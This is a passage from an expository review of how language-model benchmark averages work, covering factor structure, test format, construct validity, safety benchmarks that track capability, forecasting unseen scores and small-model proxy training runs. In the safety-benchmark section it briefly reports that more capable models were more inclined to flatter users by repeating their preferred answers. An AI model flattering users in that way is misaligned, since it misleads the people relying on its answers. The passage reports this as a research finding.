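Large leaderboards often include many closely related models, a problem that studies of people seldom face. Anyone can download an open model, train it a little more or merge it with another, and submit the result as a new entry. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed over 4,000 entries from the same leaderboard and point out that many are variants of a few base models. Counting these as separate models makes every estimate look more precise than it is and tilts the result towards whichever family people copied most. Ilić and Gignac deleted entries whose scores or names were too similar, while Kearns kept all the entries with complete results.

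Hardy and colleagues also kept them, but modelled the dependence by allowing for similarity between entries from the same contributor. They compared six possible structures, including a separate factor for each of the leaderboard's six benchmarks, a single general factor, and the bifactor model. They fitted each structure to repeated samples of individual questions and used it to predict held-out answers.

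Separate factors and the bifactor model predicted those answers about equally well, and better than a single factor did. But separate factors imply that the benchmarks are uncorrelated, and they aren't. The authors therefore preferred the bifactor model, which accounts for both the correlations and the answers. Even so, some pairs of questions were more closely related than any of the six structures allowed. The more flexible structures also fitted well after the authors shuffled which questions belonged to which benchmark, so the benchmark a question comes from is evidently a poor guide to what it has in common with other questions.

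The general factor rose steeply and consistently with model size. After accounting for it, most of the benchmark-specific factors hardly depended on size. The clear exception was MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, where larger models had an additional advantage. Instruction tuning was associated with a large gain on the factor specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions, and a loss on the factor specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. That looks like the contingent world, because developers made a choice that raised one score and left others alone or lowered them. However, the evidence is observational, and the people who tune models for instructions may differ in other ways.

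The ranking by general factor had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the leaderboard's own ranking, but the two disagreed about the leaders. Although about 90% of models in the top tenth stayed there, only one of the roughly 40 entries in the top 1% remained in the top 1%.

Near-ties at the top probably explain some of this reshuffling. The method may also explain some of it, because it estimates the general factor from each model's size, type and contributor as well as its answers. A model that is much better than its size suggests could therefore drop in the ranking.

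### How much is test format?

All 19 of Kearns's tasks were multiple choice, so some of the correlation that remained after he corrected for size could come from the format. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, examined this using 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight of the benchmarks because the models barely differed on them or the answers were hard to mark reliably. They labelled each benchmark with the concept its makers meant to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias.

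Capability labels made little difference to how strongly benchmarks correlated. Reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with each other. Summarisation was the only capability that didn't fit this pattern. Among the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, which come in more than one format, sharing a format had about twice the effect on correlation that sharing a concept did (0.275 against 0.138). When format was reduced to whether a language model marks the answers, its effect rose to 0.526 and the effect of the concept vanished.

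The benchmarks for social bias gave a similar result. Desai and colleagues found that the gender and race sections of one test agreed more closely than two different tests of gender bias did. If "gender bias" were a single trait, the two gender tests should have agreed more closely.

Format can't fully explain the general factor, because three of the largest weights in Epoch's first component belong to tests whose formats have almost nothing in common: GPQA Diamond, which is multiple choice (0.30), Aider polyglot, where models edit code in several languages (0.29), and a set of competition mathematics problems (0.28). But Desai and colleagues do show that part of the agreement between similar-looking tests will not carry over to work that looks different.

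### A cause or a basket

Air temperature moves the mercury in a thermometer, so two good thermometers in the same room must agree. A price index, by contrast, is a summary that statisticians construct by choosing a basket of things people buy, weighting each price by how much people spend on that item, and adding up the results. The index doesn't cause the prices it summarizes, and it can be useful even if the prices of bread and rent don't move together.

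Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which midwives and doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up points for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and colour. Each of the five is included because it matters, whether or not it correlates with the others.

A benchmark average means different things depending on whether the scores reflect a common cause or the average is an index defined by its tests. If the scores reflect a common cause, the tests are interchangeable samples of its effects. One can replace a saturated test without changing what the average measures, and low correlation between tests is a sign that something has gone wrong. If the average is an index, dropping a test changes what it measures. Low correlations are then no objection, and a gain on one test is a gain in the index even when nothing else improves, but the index need not predict performance on anything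 outside those tests.

Most benchmark averages, including the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, are built as summaries of the scores they combine. The ECI instead treats scores as effects of a single capability. Readers tend to interpret both that way, because they expect the number to indicate how well a model will do their own work.

A benchmark average can forecast performance on tasks outside it when the scores it combines share causes that also affect those tasks. Similarly, a price index can indicate changes in the prices of goods outside its basket, because general inflation affects them too. Model size and broad investment raise scores on many tasks that no benchmark suite contains, so it is reasonable to expect a model with a much higher average to do better on most new tasks. When two models have close averages and their developers had different priorities, we can't be very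 confident which will do better, because the order depends on factors that affect some tasks but not others.

### What would make a capability score valid?

Psychologists have argued for seventy years over what it takes for a test to measure a construct. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) applies the three main positions to language models.

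Denny Borsboom defends a causal account of validity, in which a test is valid if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores, as differences in temperature cause differences in a thermometer's readings. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too demanding for language models at present. Researchers examining the inside of networks have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or a particular landmark, but nothing that corresponds convincingly to reasoning.

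Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's inferential account treats validity as a property of the uses people make of a score. The same average might be valid for shortlisting office assistants and invalid for approving a medical device, depending on the evidence for each use. Freiesleben objects that this account does not help us work out what "reasoning" means.

He prefers the oldest account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl published in 1955. They held that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a web of relations, which they called a nomological network. A researcher writes down what reasoning should correlate with, such as working memory, and what it should be independent of, perhaps emotional intelligence, then builds a test for each narrow task and checks whether the correlations match these expectations. This method doesn't require the researcher to claim that reasoning exists as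 a thing inside the model.

If the correlations don't match the theory's predictions, either the tests or the theory may be wrong, and no rule determines which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first. He also suggests starting from the established theory of human abilities, partly because people will understand "reasoning" in its human sense whatever researchers intend. Ilić and Gignac had already tried a similar approach with four abilities from that theory, but the structure didn't fit the data.

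Borsboom's reply to the network approach is that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." He has a point about forecasting. The deep and contingent worlds produce nearly the same correlations, so fitting a network to the data can't show which one we are in. Their results differ substantially only when somebody changes how models are trained, and predicting those results requires knowing the causes. Someone who only wants to describe and compare existing models doesn't need to know them. Of the three accounts, the inferential one is the most useful to a buyer, who has one particular use in mind and can collect evidence about it.

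### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

The general factor causes the most trouble when a benchmark is supposed to measure something other than capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether safety benchmarks measure something distinct from capability (discriminant validity). Their capability score was the first principal component of 12 capability benchmarks, which captured 71% of the variance among 26 chat models. They correlated this score with scores on each safety benchmark.

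| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, questions with enough information | Foil for the bias test below | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Relying on stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful play in text adventures | −0.50 |
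| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 0.675, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA tracked general capability more closely than capability tests typically track each other. A developer could train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise, and announce progress on honesty, which the paper calls safetywashing. The negative correlations mean that the more capable models were more inclined to flatter.

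Whether two scores rise together can depend on the choice of metric alone. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Ren and colleagues measured calibration by the Brier score, a common formula that also rewards being right, and found a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy. With a formula that measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, the correlation was 0.20.

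If a safety benchmark correlates highly with the capability average, its score adds little information to that average. The benchmark may still be relevant to safety, since a model that states fewer falsehoods may be safer in some uses.

The warning had limited effect. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, often the only measure of bias that developers report for a new commercial model, still agreed better with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. The test items may explain why. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it is bad at reading.

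*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, analyzes benchmarks question by question. Ai2 collected the answers of 100 open models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six for reasoning and ten for safety. It then fitted a version of item response theory that allows for more than one ability, without using information about what each benchmark was meant to measure. Ai2 found two dimensions, which match general reasoning and safety, and found them again each time it repeated the analysis.

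BBQ correlated at 0.85 with the reasoning dimension and not at all with safety. WMDP, which tests for knowledge useful in making weapons and counts ignorance as safe, correlated at −0.89 with reasoning. Other benchmarks mixed dimensions. Most of HarmBench, which checks whether models comply with harmful requests, grouped with safety, but its questions about reproducing copyrighted lyrics leaned towards reasoning. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), a separate audit of HarmBench, also rejects the idea that one factor explains the benchmark's results.

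The two dimensions correctly predicted whether a model would get an unseen question right in 79% of cases, compared with 70% for a guess based on the model's overall score on that benchmark. But the plain average was slightly better at ranking models on unseen questions. The dimensions also depend on the benchmarks and models used. The sixteen benchmarks were chosen for reasoning and safety, so the analysis was likely to find those two dimensions, and all the models date from March 2025 or earlier.

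The six benchmarks that most clearly measured safety had correlations with reasoning ranging from −0.16 to 0.40. Whatever makes capability scores rise together only weakly affects whether a model refuses a dangerous request. A hospital or school that picks the model with the highest average learns almost nothing about whether it will refuse such requests, and would have to test for that separately.

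## Predicting a benchmark a model has not taken

Most buyers want a forecast about work that no benchmark covers, and nobody has the results to check such a forecast against. A forecast of a benchmark score is easier to check, because researchers can set aside a model's score on one benchmark, predict it from the model's other scores and measure the error. This is an easy test of the third premise, that whatever raises the average also determines performance on the untested task, because benchmarks resemble each other more than they resemble jobs. If averages failed this test, there would be little reason to trust them as forecasts of other work.

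### Keeping the answer out of the forecast

In leave-one-benchmark-out prediction, a researcher removes one benchmark from the table of scores and summarises each model by its remaining scores, for instance by their mean. The researcher uses some of the models to work out how that summary relates to scores on the removed benchmark, then predicts the other models' scores on it and compares the predictions with the real scores. The researcher repeats this for each benchmark.

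The benchmark being predicted must be left out of the summary score used to predict it. An average of four unrelated benchmarks has a correlation of 0.5 with each of them only because each makes up a quarter of the average, not because the average can predict any of them. With twelve unrelated benchmarks, the correlation from this overlap is still 0.29.

The answer can also leak in less obvious ways. If the researcher estimates factors from all the models before setting some aside, those factors already reflect the scores to be predicted. A near copy of the missing benchmark may still be in the table under another name. If the predictor is a language model, it may have memorized the score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, had GPT-5.5 predict a model's hidden scores from its known scores and the scores of five similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points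 with the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 points without them. The names let it use information about the models from its training, possibly including the published score.

### Observational scaling laws

Ordinary scaling laws relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it, and each holds only for a family of models built in the same way. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) replaces computing power with capability measured by benchmarks, which makes it possible to pool models from many developers.

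They collected scores for 77 models on eight standard benchmarks, including MMLU, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and a programming test. Three principal components covered about 97% of the variance. The first, roughly an average of all eight tests, covered nearly 80% by itself. They then assumed that accuracy on a new task follows an S-curve:

accuracy = σ(α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃),

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three component scores. The weights β, which say how much each component matters for the task, and the constant α come from fitting the curve to weaker models. The curve then predicts the stronger ones.

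Ruan and colleagues tried this on tasks that people had called "emergent" because small models fail at them and larger ones suddenly seem to succeed, such as unscrambling words and three-digit subtraction. For the word task, they fitted the curve to 47 models and used it to predict the performance of 30 models trained with more computing power. For the arithmetic tasks, they left GSM8K out of the predictors because it tests much the same ability. The curves predicted the stronger models' performance much better than computing power did. They also published their curves in advance and checked them four months later against 20 newer models. The predictions held up, even for Llama 3.1-405B, one of the largest open models of the time.

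Their best-known result is that ordinary benchmarks predicted how well GPT-4 would work as an agent, taking many steps to finish a task. There is less evidence for this result. They held back the top tenth of models on each of two agent benchmarks, GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one and only GPT-4 on the other. All three predictions were accurate, which is encouraging, but three are too few to show how often the method would miss.

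Zeng and Papailiopoulos later tested observational scaling laws on a table of public scores with gaps in 77% of its cells, compared with under 5% in the original data. Using the eight best-covered benchmarks as predictors, the method had a median error of 5.9 points. When they filled in all the gaps first, the error rose to 12.2. Their own method had an error of 4.6 points. They add that observational scaling laws are better for predicting a strong model's scores when only weaker models are available, which their comparison did not involve.

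### Filling in a mostly empty table

Zeng and Papailiopoulos used matrix completion to predict the missing scores in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. The method starts from an overall level for each model and each benchmark, then adds a correction based on two numbers per model and two per benchmark. It fits all of these values to the known scores and uses them to predict every missing one. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) lists matrix completion and observational scaling laws among the current ways to predict unmeasured scores.

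In their comparison of methods, one number per model was enough to get most of the improvement over a naive guess. The naive guess, which was each benchmark's average score for every model, missed by about 16% of the true score. Adjusting it for the model's overall strength cut the error to about 12%, a method with a single factor cut it to about 10%, and the full method cut it to 7.8%.

The predictions were less good at ranking models with similar scores. They put pairs of models in the right order on a benchmark 83.8% of the time, and 92.1% of the time when the true scores were at least five points apart. These figures imply an accuracy of about 56% for pairs less than five points apart, where guessing would get 50%. The 56% is only an estimate, because the other two figures are medians across benchmarks.

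Zeng and Papailiopoulos also predicted the scores of 27 newly released models from tables that contained only earlier models. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score for the new model, 4.8 with five, and 2.6 with ten. The last figure understates the error because they counted each known score as a prediction with zero error. Models in the table have 31 scores on average, so with ten known, about a third of the errors were automatically zero.

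Errors were larger for benchmarks that few models had taken and for those with widely varying scores. Weak models and models unlike any other in the table were also harder to predict. Removing every benchmark in the same category as the target made no detectable difference, but removing the ones that correlated most strongly with it did. A mathematics test can therefore be predictable without any other mathematics tests in the table, as long as something in the table correlates with it, which is not always the case. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) repeated the exercise on 54 measures of agentic work, scored from 0 to 1. The median error was 0.063, but on the least predictable measure it was about 0.22.

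### Four economic benchmarks

Public tables mix scores from many sources, including many scores supplied by developers. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, avoided this by using only the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, where one company runs every test under the same conditions. On 6 July 2026 it listed 548 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Zhu used twelve benchmarks and kept the 421 configurations with enough scores on them.

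Four of the twelve benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid work: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench v2.1 (command-line jobs), and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking (using tools to serve customers). The company had run three of these on few models, so only 96 configurations had all twelve scores, and all the main results come from those 96.

Zhu fixed the hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis.

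| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of common variance | 74.5% | Yes |
| That factor tracks release date | R² of at least 0.30 | 0.505 | Yes |
| Removing the effect of date shrinks its share | By at least 15 points | 14.9 points, to 59.6% | No |
| Economic benchmarks form a factor of their own | A retained factor on which all four load strongly | Only one factor retained | No |
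| Several factors predict economic benchmarks better than a plain mean | Interval for the gain excludes zero, and most of the four benefit | Gain of 0.037, interval 0.019 to 0.055 | Yes, with linear methods |

When Zhu extracts three factors, the first accounts for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share. The planned rule for choosing the number of factors kept only one, which would account for 100% of the shared variance by definition.

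The near miss on the third hypothesis is not informative. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no effect of date and with an effect twice as large as Zhu expected. The plan had also called for one row per model instead of one per configuration, and analysed that way the drop was 24.1 points, which would have passed. The threshold came from a misreading of Kearns's results. Zhu reports all of this, and says that the evidence for the plan's timing is weaker than a public registry would give, because file records date the plan to 59 minutes before the data but it was deposited later.

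Zhu predicted scores on each economic benchmark from scores on the other eleven. To prevent data leakage, he re-estimated the factors within each training set and used those estimates to score the remaining models.

| Predictor | R² on the economic benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Release timing and scale | 0.459 |
| Mean of the other benchmarks | 0.771 |
| First factor alone | 0.110 |
| Three factors | 0.808 |
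| Three factors plus details of the model | 0.800 |

The plain mean accounts for more than three quarters of the variation in scores on tests that were not used to compute it. Predicting from three factors instead of the mean reduces the typical error by about 9%, from 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations.

The first factor is supposed to be the general one, but its low figure of 0.110, compared with 0.771 for the mean, is not evidence against a general factor. The figure is probably low because Zhu rotated the three factors and then scored the models with weights that remove much of what the factors have in common. The scores on the first factor therefore mostly reflect how it differs from the other two.

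The advantage of three factors over the mean depends on the prediction method. Zhu found it with ridge regression, which fits straight-line relationships and discourages large weights, and with a similar linear method. The mean did better on all four benchmarks when he used random forests or gradient boosting, which sort models into groups by thresholds and predict from the groups. Those methods fitted the data worse in every comparison, and 96 configurations are a small sample for them, so the linear result deserves more trust. Three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by slightly more on average, so the gain has little to do with paid work in particular.

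Zhu never withheld all four economic benchmarks at once. The forecast of GDPval could use Terminal-Bench v2.1 and both customer-service tests, and the forecast of Terminal-Bench v2.1 could use Terminal-Bench Hard, a similar test that Zhu classed as scientific coding. The R² of 0.771 therefore shows how well a mean predicts a benchmark when it already includes similar tests. A company whose work resembles nothing in the suite should expect a less accurate forecast, though how much less accurate is unknown.

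### How the two tests can disagree

The economic benchmarks do not form a factor of their own, but several factors predict them better than a single number does. These findings are consistent because the structural test is much stricter than the test of prediction.

Each of the twelve standardised benchmarks contributes one unit of variance, for a total of twelve. The first component accounts for 9.53 units, leaving 2.47. Under parallel analysis, the planned rule, a second component had to account for more than 1.57 units, nearly two thirds of the remainder, to count as a factor. It accounted for 0.91, which is too little to qualify but enough to improve a forecast by a few hundredths.

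When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, after adjusting for date, all four economic benchmarks loaded on the same one, at between 0.50 and 1.01. But AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, also loaded on that factor at 0.69, more strongly than either customer-service test, so "economic ability" is a poor name for the factor.

Zhu concludes that anyone who calls a benchmark valid should say which of the two tests it passed. The predictive test matters more to a forecaster, because a dimension doesn't have to be large to be useful.

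### Release date as a confounder

Scores on all twelve benchmarks rise steeply with release date, and that alone would make them correlate. Suppose two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.79, the average between pairs in Zhu's data, and each has a correlation of 0.7 with release date. Among models released on the same day, the correlation would be

(0.79 − 0.7²) / (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.59.

About a quarter of the agreement was the calendar.

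Newer models are trained on better data with better methods, and they really are better. Someone deciding whether to replace a 2024 model with a 2026 one is right to rely on that trend, though they hardly need a benchmark average to know about it. Zhu got an R² of 0.459 from release timing and scale alone. The trend doesn't help someone compare two models released in the same month.

### Choosing between models released in the same month

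Even without any time trend, a correlation shrinks when the models compared are more alike. Statisticians call this range restriction. For example, height predicts success at basketball much better in the general population than among professionals, who are all tall.

If the average has a correlation of r with a task across all models, and a buyer's candidates have only a fraction u of the full spread in their averages, the correlation among the candidates is

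r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r = 0.90 and u = 0.25, the numerator is 0.225 and the denominator is √(0.19 + 0.051) ≈ 0.49, so r′ is about 0.46. The formula assumes a straight-line relation with the same scatter everywhere. If scores also follow a bell curve, one can calculate how often the model with the higher average would do better on the task.

| Spread of the candidates' averages | Correlation with the task | Higher average wins |
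|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.90 | 86% of pairs |
| Half | 0.72 | 76% |
| A quarter | 0.46 | 65% |
| A tenth | 0.20 | 56% |

The forecast is no less accurate in points when it covers only strong models, but a typical error that is small compared with the gap between a weak model and a strong one is large compared with the gap between two strong ones. Zhu's R² of 0.771 would therefore fall to about 0.17 among models with a quarter of the spread.

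How much the models differ in ability matters more here than when they were released. The average can reliably distinguish a large flagship from a small, cheap model released in the same month. If two flagships are only a point or two apart, a buyer should shortlist both and choose by trying them on samples of the work. Published correlations between benchmarks, such as Epoch's median of 0.73, mostly come from wide ranges of models, so they overstate how much the average can help this buyer.

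A model can do better or worse on one kind of work than its other scores predict. Zhu's three-factor forecasts of GDPval scores were good overall, with an R² of 0.88, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored clearly lower than forecast, and Grok 4.3 without reasoning scored more than a standard deviation higher than forecast.

### Tests written for one occupation

A cheap test of a specific job might separate closely matched models when the general average can't. In July 2026, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated such tests automatically for *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*. GPT-5-mini played a worker in a given occupation and wrote requests that such a person might send to a chatbot. A stronger model checked that each request was realistic and answerable. Ten models then responded to 50 requests for each of 43 occupations, and a language model judged their responses against those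 of a reference model.

They compared the resulting rankings with GDPval's for the same occupations and found a mean rank correlation of 0.67. They estimate that their questions cost under $1,000 to produce and GDPval's over $500,000, a figure in which they have low to medium confidence. GDPval is better at testing finished work, such as a complete legal brief, while the generated questions test steps along the way, such as the research for one.

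General capability benchmarks also predicted the GDPval rankings. The generated tests predicted them at least as well in most comparisons, but only seven of nine results were statistically significant. With ten models, a rank correlation of 0.67 for one occupation is compatible with anything from almost no relation to a very strong one. Averaging over 43 occupations reduces this uncertainty less than it seems to, because the same ten models appear in all of them.

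The comparison was also limited to individual benchmarks. Wan and colleagues did not test an average of many benchmarks, which is usually a better predictor than any one of them. Their other results suggest that a test's subject affects how models rank less than one might hope. Rankings were similar across 143 tests built from real users' requests, each covering a different work activity. Of the 37 tests with a clear winner, gpt-oss-120b came first in 35.

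### Rating questions instead of comparing models

All the methods so far rely on how scores vary across a group of models. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, start instead from the questions. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences, with levels from 0 to 5 and above. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and the researchers call the rated collection ADeLe (annotated demand levels). On a sample of the questions, GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.

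A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. To measure how often a model succeeds at level 3 of logical reasoning, for example, researchers use only questions that demand no more than level 3 of anything else, so that a failure is unlikely to have another cause. Ability and demand can then be compared directly. A mid-sized DeepSeek model has abilities of 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. A typical GSM8K question demands levels 2, 1 and 0 of these, and the model answers 90.5% of GSM8K questions correctly. The hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, demands about level 4 and sometimes 5, and the model answers 13.3% correctly.

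The ratings also show that a benchmark can test abilities its name doesn't suggest. MedCalcBench is supposed to test medical calculation, but its questions were both demanding and varied on only one scale, attention, which is the ability to find the relevant details in a text. A hospital that included the benchmark in an average as a medical score would therefore be measuring careful reading.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models. Each predictor uses a question's ratings to estimate the probability that its model will answer correctly. The researchers measured success by AUROC, which is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does using the model's average accuracy as the forecast for every question, because every question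 then gets the same probability.

| Questions to predict | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of the training | 0.81 |
| Whole benchmarks left out | 0.75 |

A Llama model trained directly on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but it fell to 0.79 on new tasks and declined more steeply than the ratings did on new benchmarks. These figures aren't comparable with Zhu's R², because they measure how well a method predicts which questions a given model will fail, while Zhu's R² measures how well a method predicts the way models compare on a whole test. A buyer who needs to know when to send a case to a human needs predictions about individual questions, which no average can provide.

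The ADeLe Team object that factor analysis depends on which models are in the sample. An ability that all of them have, or that none have, causes no differences between them and so produces no factor. If next year's models differ in new ways, the factors will change. The team make a similar complaint about the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose scale depends on the other models and benchmarks in the fit.

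The objection matters more for some forecasts than for others. Factor analysis misses an ability that all the candidates share equally, but such an ability can't affect how they rank. Missing it matters when the aim is to say whether any of them is good enough, or when the new task demands something that no benchmark in the suite did. The team also find it inconsistent to credit models with one to three capabilities while admitting that their performance is uneven. But both can be true, because a count of factors describes how models differ from each other, and a whole generation of models can be uneven in the same way.

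Their own method depends on a set of rubrics and how GPT-4o applies them, rather than on a group of models. It covers only text, and the newest models tested were OpenAI's o1 and small relatives of DeepSeek-R1. The collection has very few questions above level 5, so it would need harder ones to locate the limits of the leading models of late 2026. A new model also has to answer a large set of rated questions before anyone can predict its results. After that, a company could have its own questions rated and get a forecast for each. The drop from 0.84 to 0.75 is a guide to how much accuracy the forecasts might lose if the company's questions are unlike those in the collection.

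## Forecasting a large model from small training runs

Developers also use benchmarks to decide how to train a large language model. Before training, they have to choose the training text, the design of the network and settings such as how fast it learns. The full training run may cost millions of dollars, so they can't try every option at full size. Instead, they train a small model for each option, compare the benchmark scores, and use the option that scored best for the large model. This works only if that option is also the best one for the large model.

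Forecasting from small models is difficult because they fail at many of the tasks developers care about. Guessing earns 25% on a test with four options per question, so if small models trained on five different collections of text all score between 24% and 26%, the differences are probably luck. The scores can even mislead developers. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) tracked a model with 1 billion parameters on MATH500, a set of competition problems. Its accuracy tended to fall during training, while larger models trained on the same text improved steadily.

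### Predicting the score and predicting the winner

A forecast that is too high by the same amount for every option still puts the options in the right order. But a small error can reverse the order when the options are close. If two corpora are forecast to score 51 and 52, and the large models trained on them score 52 and 51, each forecast is off by only one point, but the developer picks the worse corpus. Someone choosing a corpus needs only the order, while someone deciding whether a planned model will be dangerous enough to need special precautions needs the score.

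Decision accuracy measures how often the order is right:

decision accuracy = pairs of options in the right order / all pairs of options.

Take four corpora, with a small and a large model trained on each.

| Corpus | Small model's score | Large model's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 52 |
| B | 41 | 51 |
| C | 38 | 48 |
| D | 35 | 44 |

Four corpora make six pairs. The small models rank A and B in the wrong order and the other five pairs correctly, so decision accuracy is 5/6, or 83%, compared with an average of 50% for random guessing. (Without ties, decision accuracy is Kendall's τ rescaled from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1.) The developer picks B and loses one point. If the small models had swapped C and D instead, decision accuracy would be the same, but the developer would lose nothing. If they had ranked C first and kept the others in the right order, decision accuracy would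 be 67% and the developer would lose four points. Decision accuracy counts all misordered pairs equally, though a developer mainly cares about mistakes at the top of the ranking.

### DataDecide

Checking decision accuracy requires training large models on the rejected options too, which developers rarely do. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) did it at a modest scale in *DataDecide*. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora. They trained each combination three times with different random seeds, which set the network's starting values and the order of the text, for a total of 1,050 models. The corpora included well-known public collections such as C4, Dolma and FineWeb-Edu, and versions the researchers had filtered, mixed or stripped of duplicates. Each full run used 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The whole project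 took about 820,000 hours of computing on high-end chips.

The researchers scored the models on OLMES, a suite of ten multiple-choice benchmarks that includes MMLU, two sets of school science questions called ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, and several tests of common sense. For each question, they computed the probability that the model gave to the text of each option, adjusted for its length, and took the option with the highest result as the model's answer.

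Ranking the 25 corpora by the average scores of models with 150 million parameters put about 80% of the 300 pairs in the same order as the 1-billion-parameter models did, so about 60 pairs were wrong. Each small run takes about 2% of the computing power of a large one, so all 25 together take about half as much as a single large run. Each tenfold increase in computing power raised decision accuracy, the share of pairs ordered correctly, by roughly the same amount. For the same computing power, training a small model to the end and stopping a larger one early gave equally accurate rankings.

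The computing power needed for a useful prediction varied greatly by task. On ARC Easy, runs with 100,000 times less computing power than the target already ranked the corpora fairly well. MMLU also needed little computing power, but HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, needed far more. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the ranking was little better than chance until the predictor was a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model.

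### The right answer is itself an average

DataDecide defines the better corpus as the one whose large models have the higher mean score on the ten OLMES tasks. The 80% figure therefore measures how well an average at a small size predicts the same average at a larger size. It doesn't measure whether the better corpus makes a more useful model, which depends on the assumptions behind treating any average as a measure of usefulness. A corpus full of educational web pages might do better on science questions and worse on questions about social situations, and a company building a conversation partner might be better off with a corpus with a lower average.

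The result also depends on how the tasks are weighted. All ten count equally in the average, but those on which the corpora differ most have the largest effective weight. Weighting the questions differently, for example by their social value, could change which corpora win, and therefore the decision accuracy, even with the same trained models.

The large models' scores also vary by chance. For some corpora, the scores of runs that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most tasks. Averaging three runs reduces that to about 1.2 points. If two corpora's average scores on a task differ by less than that, the experiment hasn't established which corpus is better, and even a perfect forecasting method would appear to get some of these pairs wrong.

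### What multiple-choice accuracy hides

A small model's accuracy can stay flat or fall while the model is learning. Suppose a small model assigns a probability of 1.0% to the right answer to a question and 0.8%, 0.5% and 0.2% to the three wrong answers. It gets the question right because the right answer has the highest probability. A larger model assigns 2.0% to the right answer and 2.4%, 0.4% and 0.2% to the wrong ones. It gets the question wrong because one wrong answer now has a higher probability than the right answer, even though the right answer's probability has doubled.

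In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how much predictability is lost at each stage of this calculation. Across five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, they correlated each question's score with the computing power used in training. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the logarithm of the right answer's probability. When they divided that probability by the total for all the listed options, only about 40% did. Scoring each answer as right or wrong reduced the correlations further. Predicting accuracy therefore also requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers, and nothing in the training process makes those follow a simple trend.

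Magnusson and colleagues found the same weakness when ranking corpora. With small models, the average probability of the right answer ranked the corpora at least as well as accuracy did, and clearly better on five of the ten tasks. The total probability of all the options worked about as well, possibly because a model trained on text about the subject gives all of them a higher probability. Measures that subtract the wrong answers' probabilities, or divide by them, performed like accuracy. Using probabilities and 0.01% of the target model's computing power, the researchers ranked more than 80% of pairs of corpora correctly on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests. The advantage disappeared as the small models approached the size of the large ones, and the small models' accuracy then predicted the large models' accuracy better than probabilities did.

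Ranking the small models by probability did not improve decision accuracy on two mathematics tests. Decision accuracy on those tests passed 80% only when the researchers also ranked the large models by probability. That changes what is being forecast, so a developer who wants correct solutions would have to show that probability is a good substitute for correctness.

### Signal and noise

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a cheap way to tell in advance which benchmarks will rank options reliably. They define two quantities:

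signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, across models trained with similar computing power;

noise = standard deviation / mean score, across the last few saved copies of one model during training.

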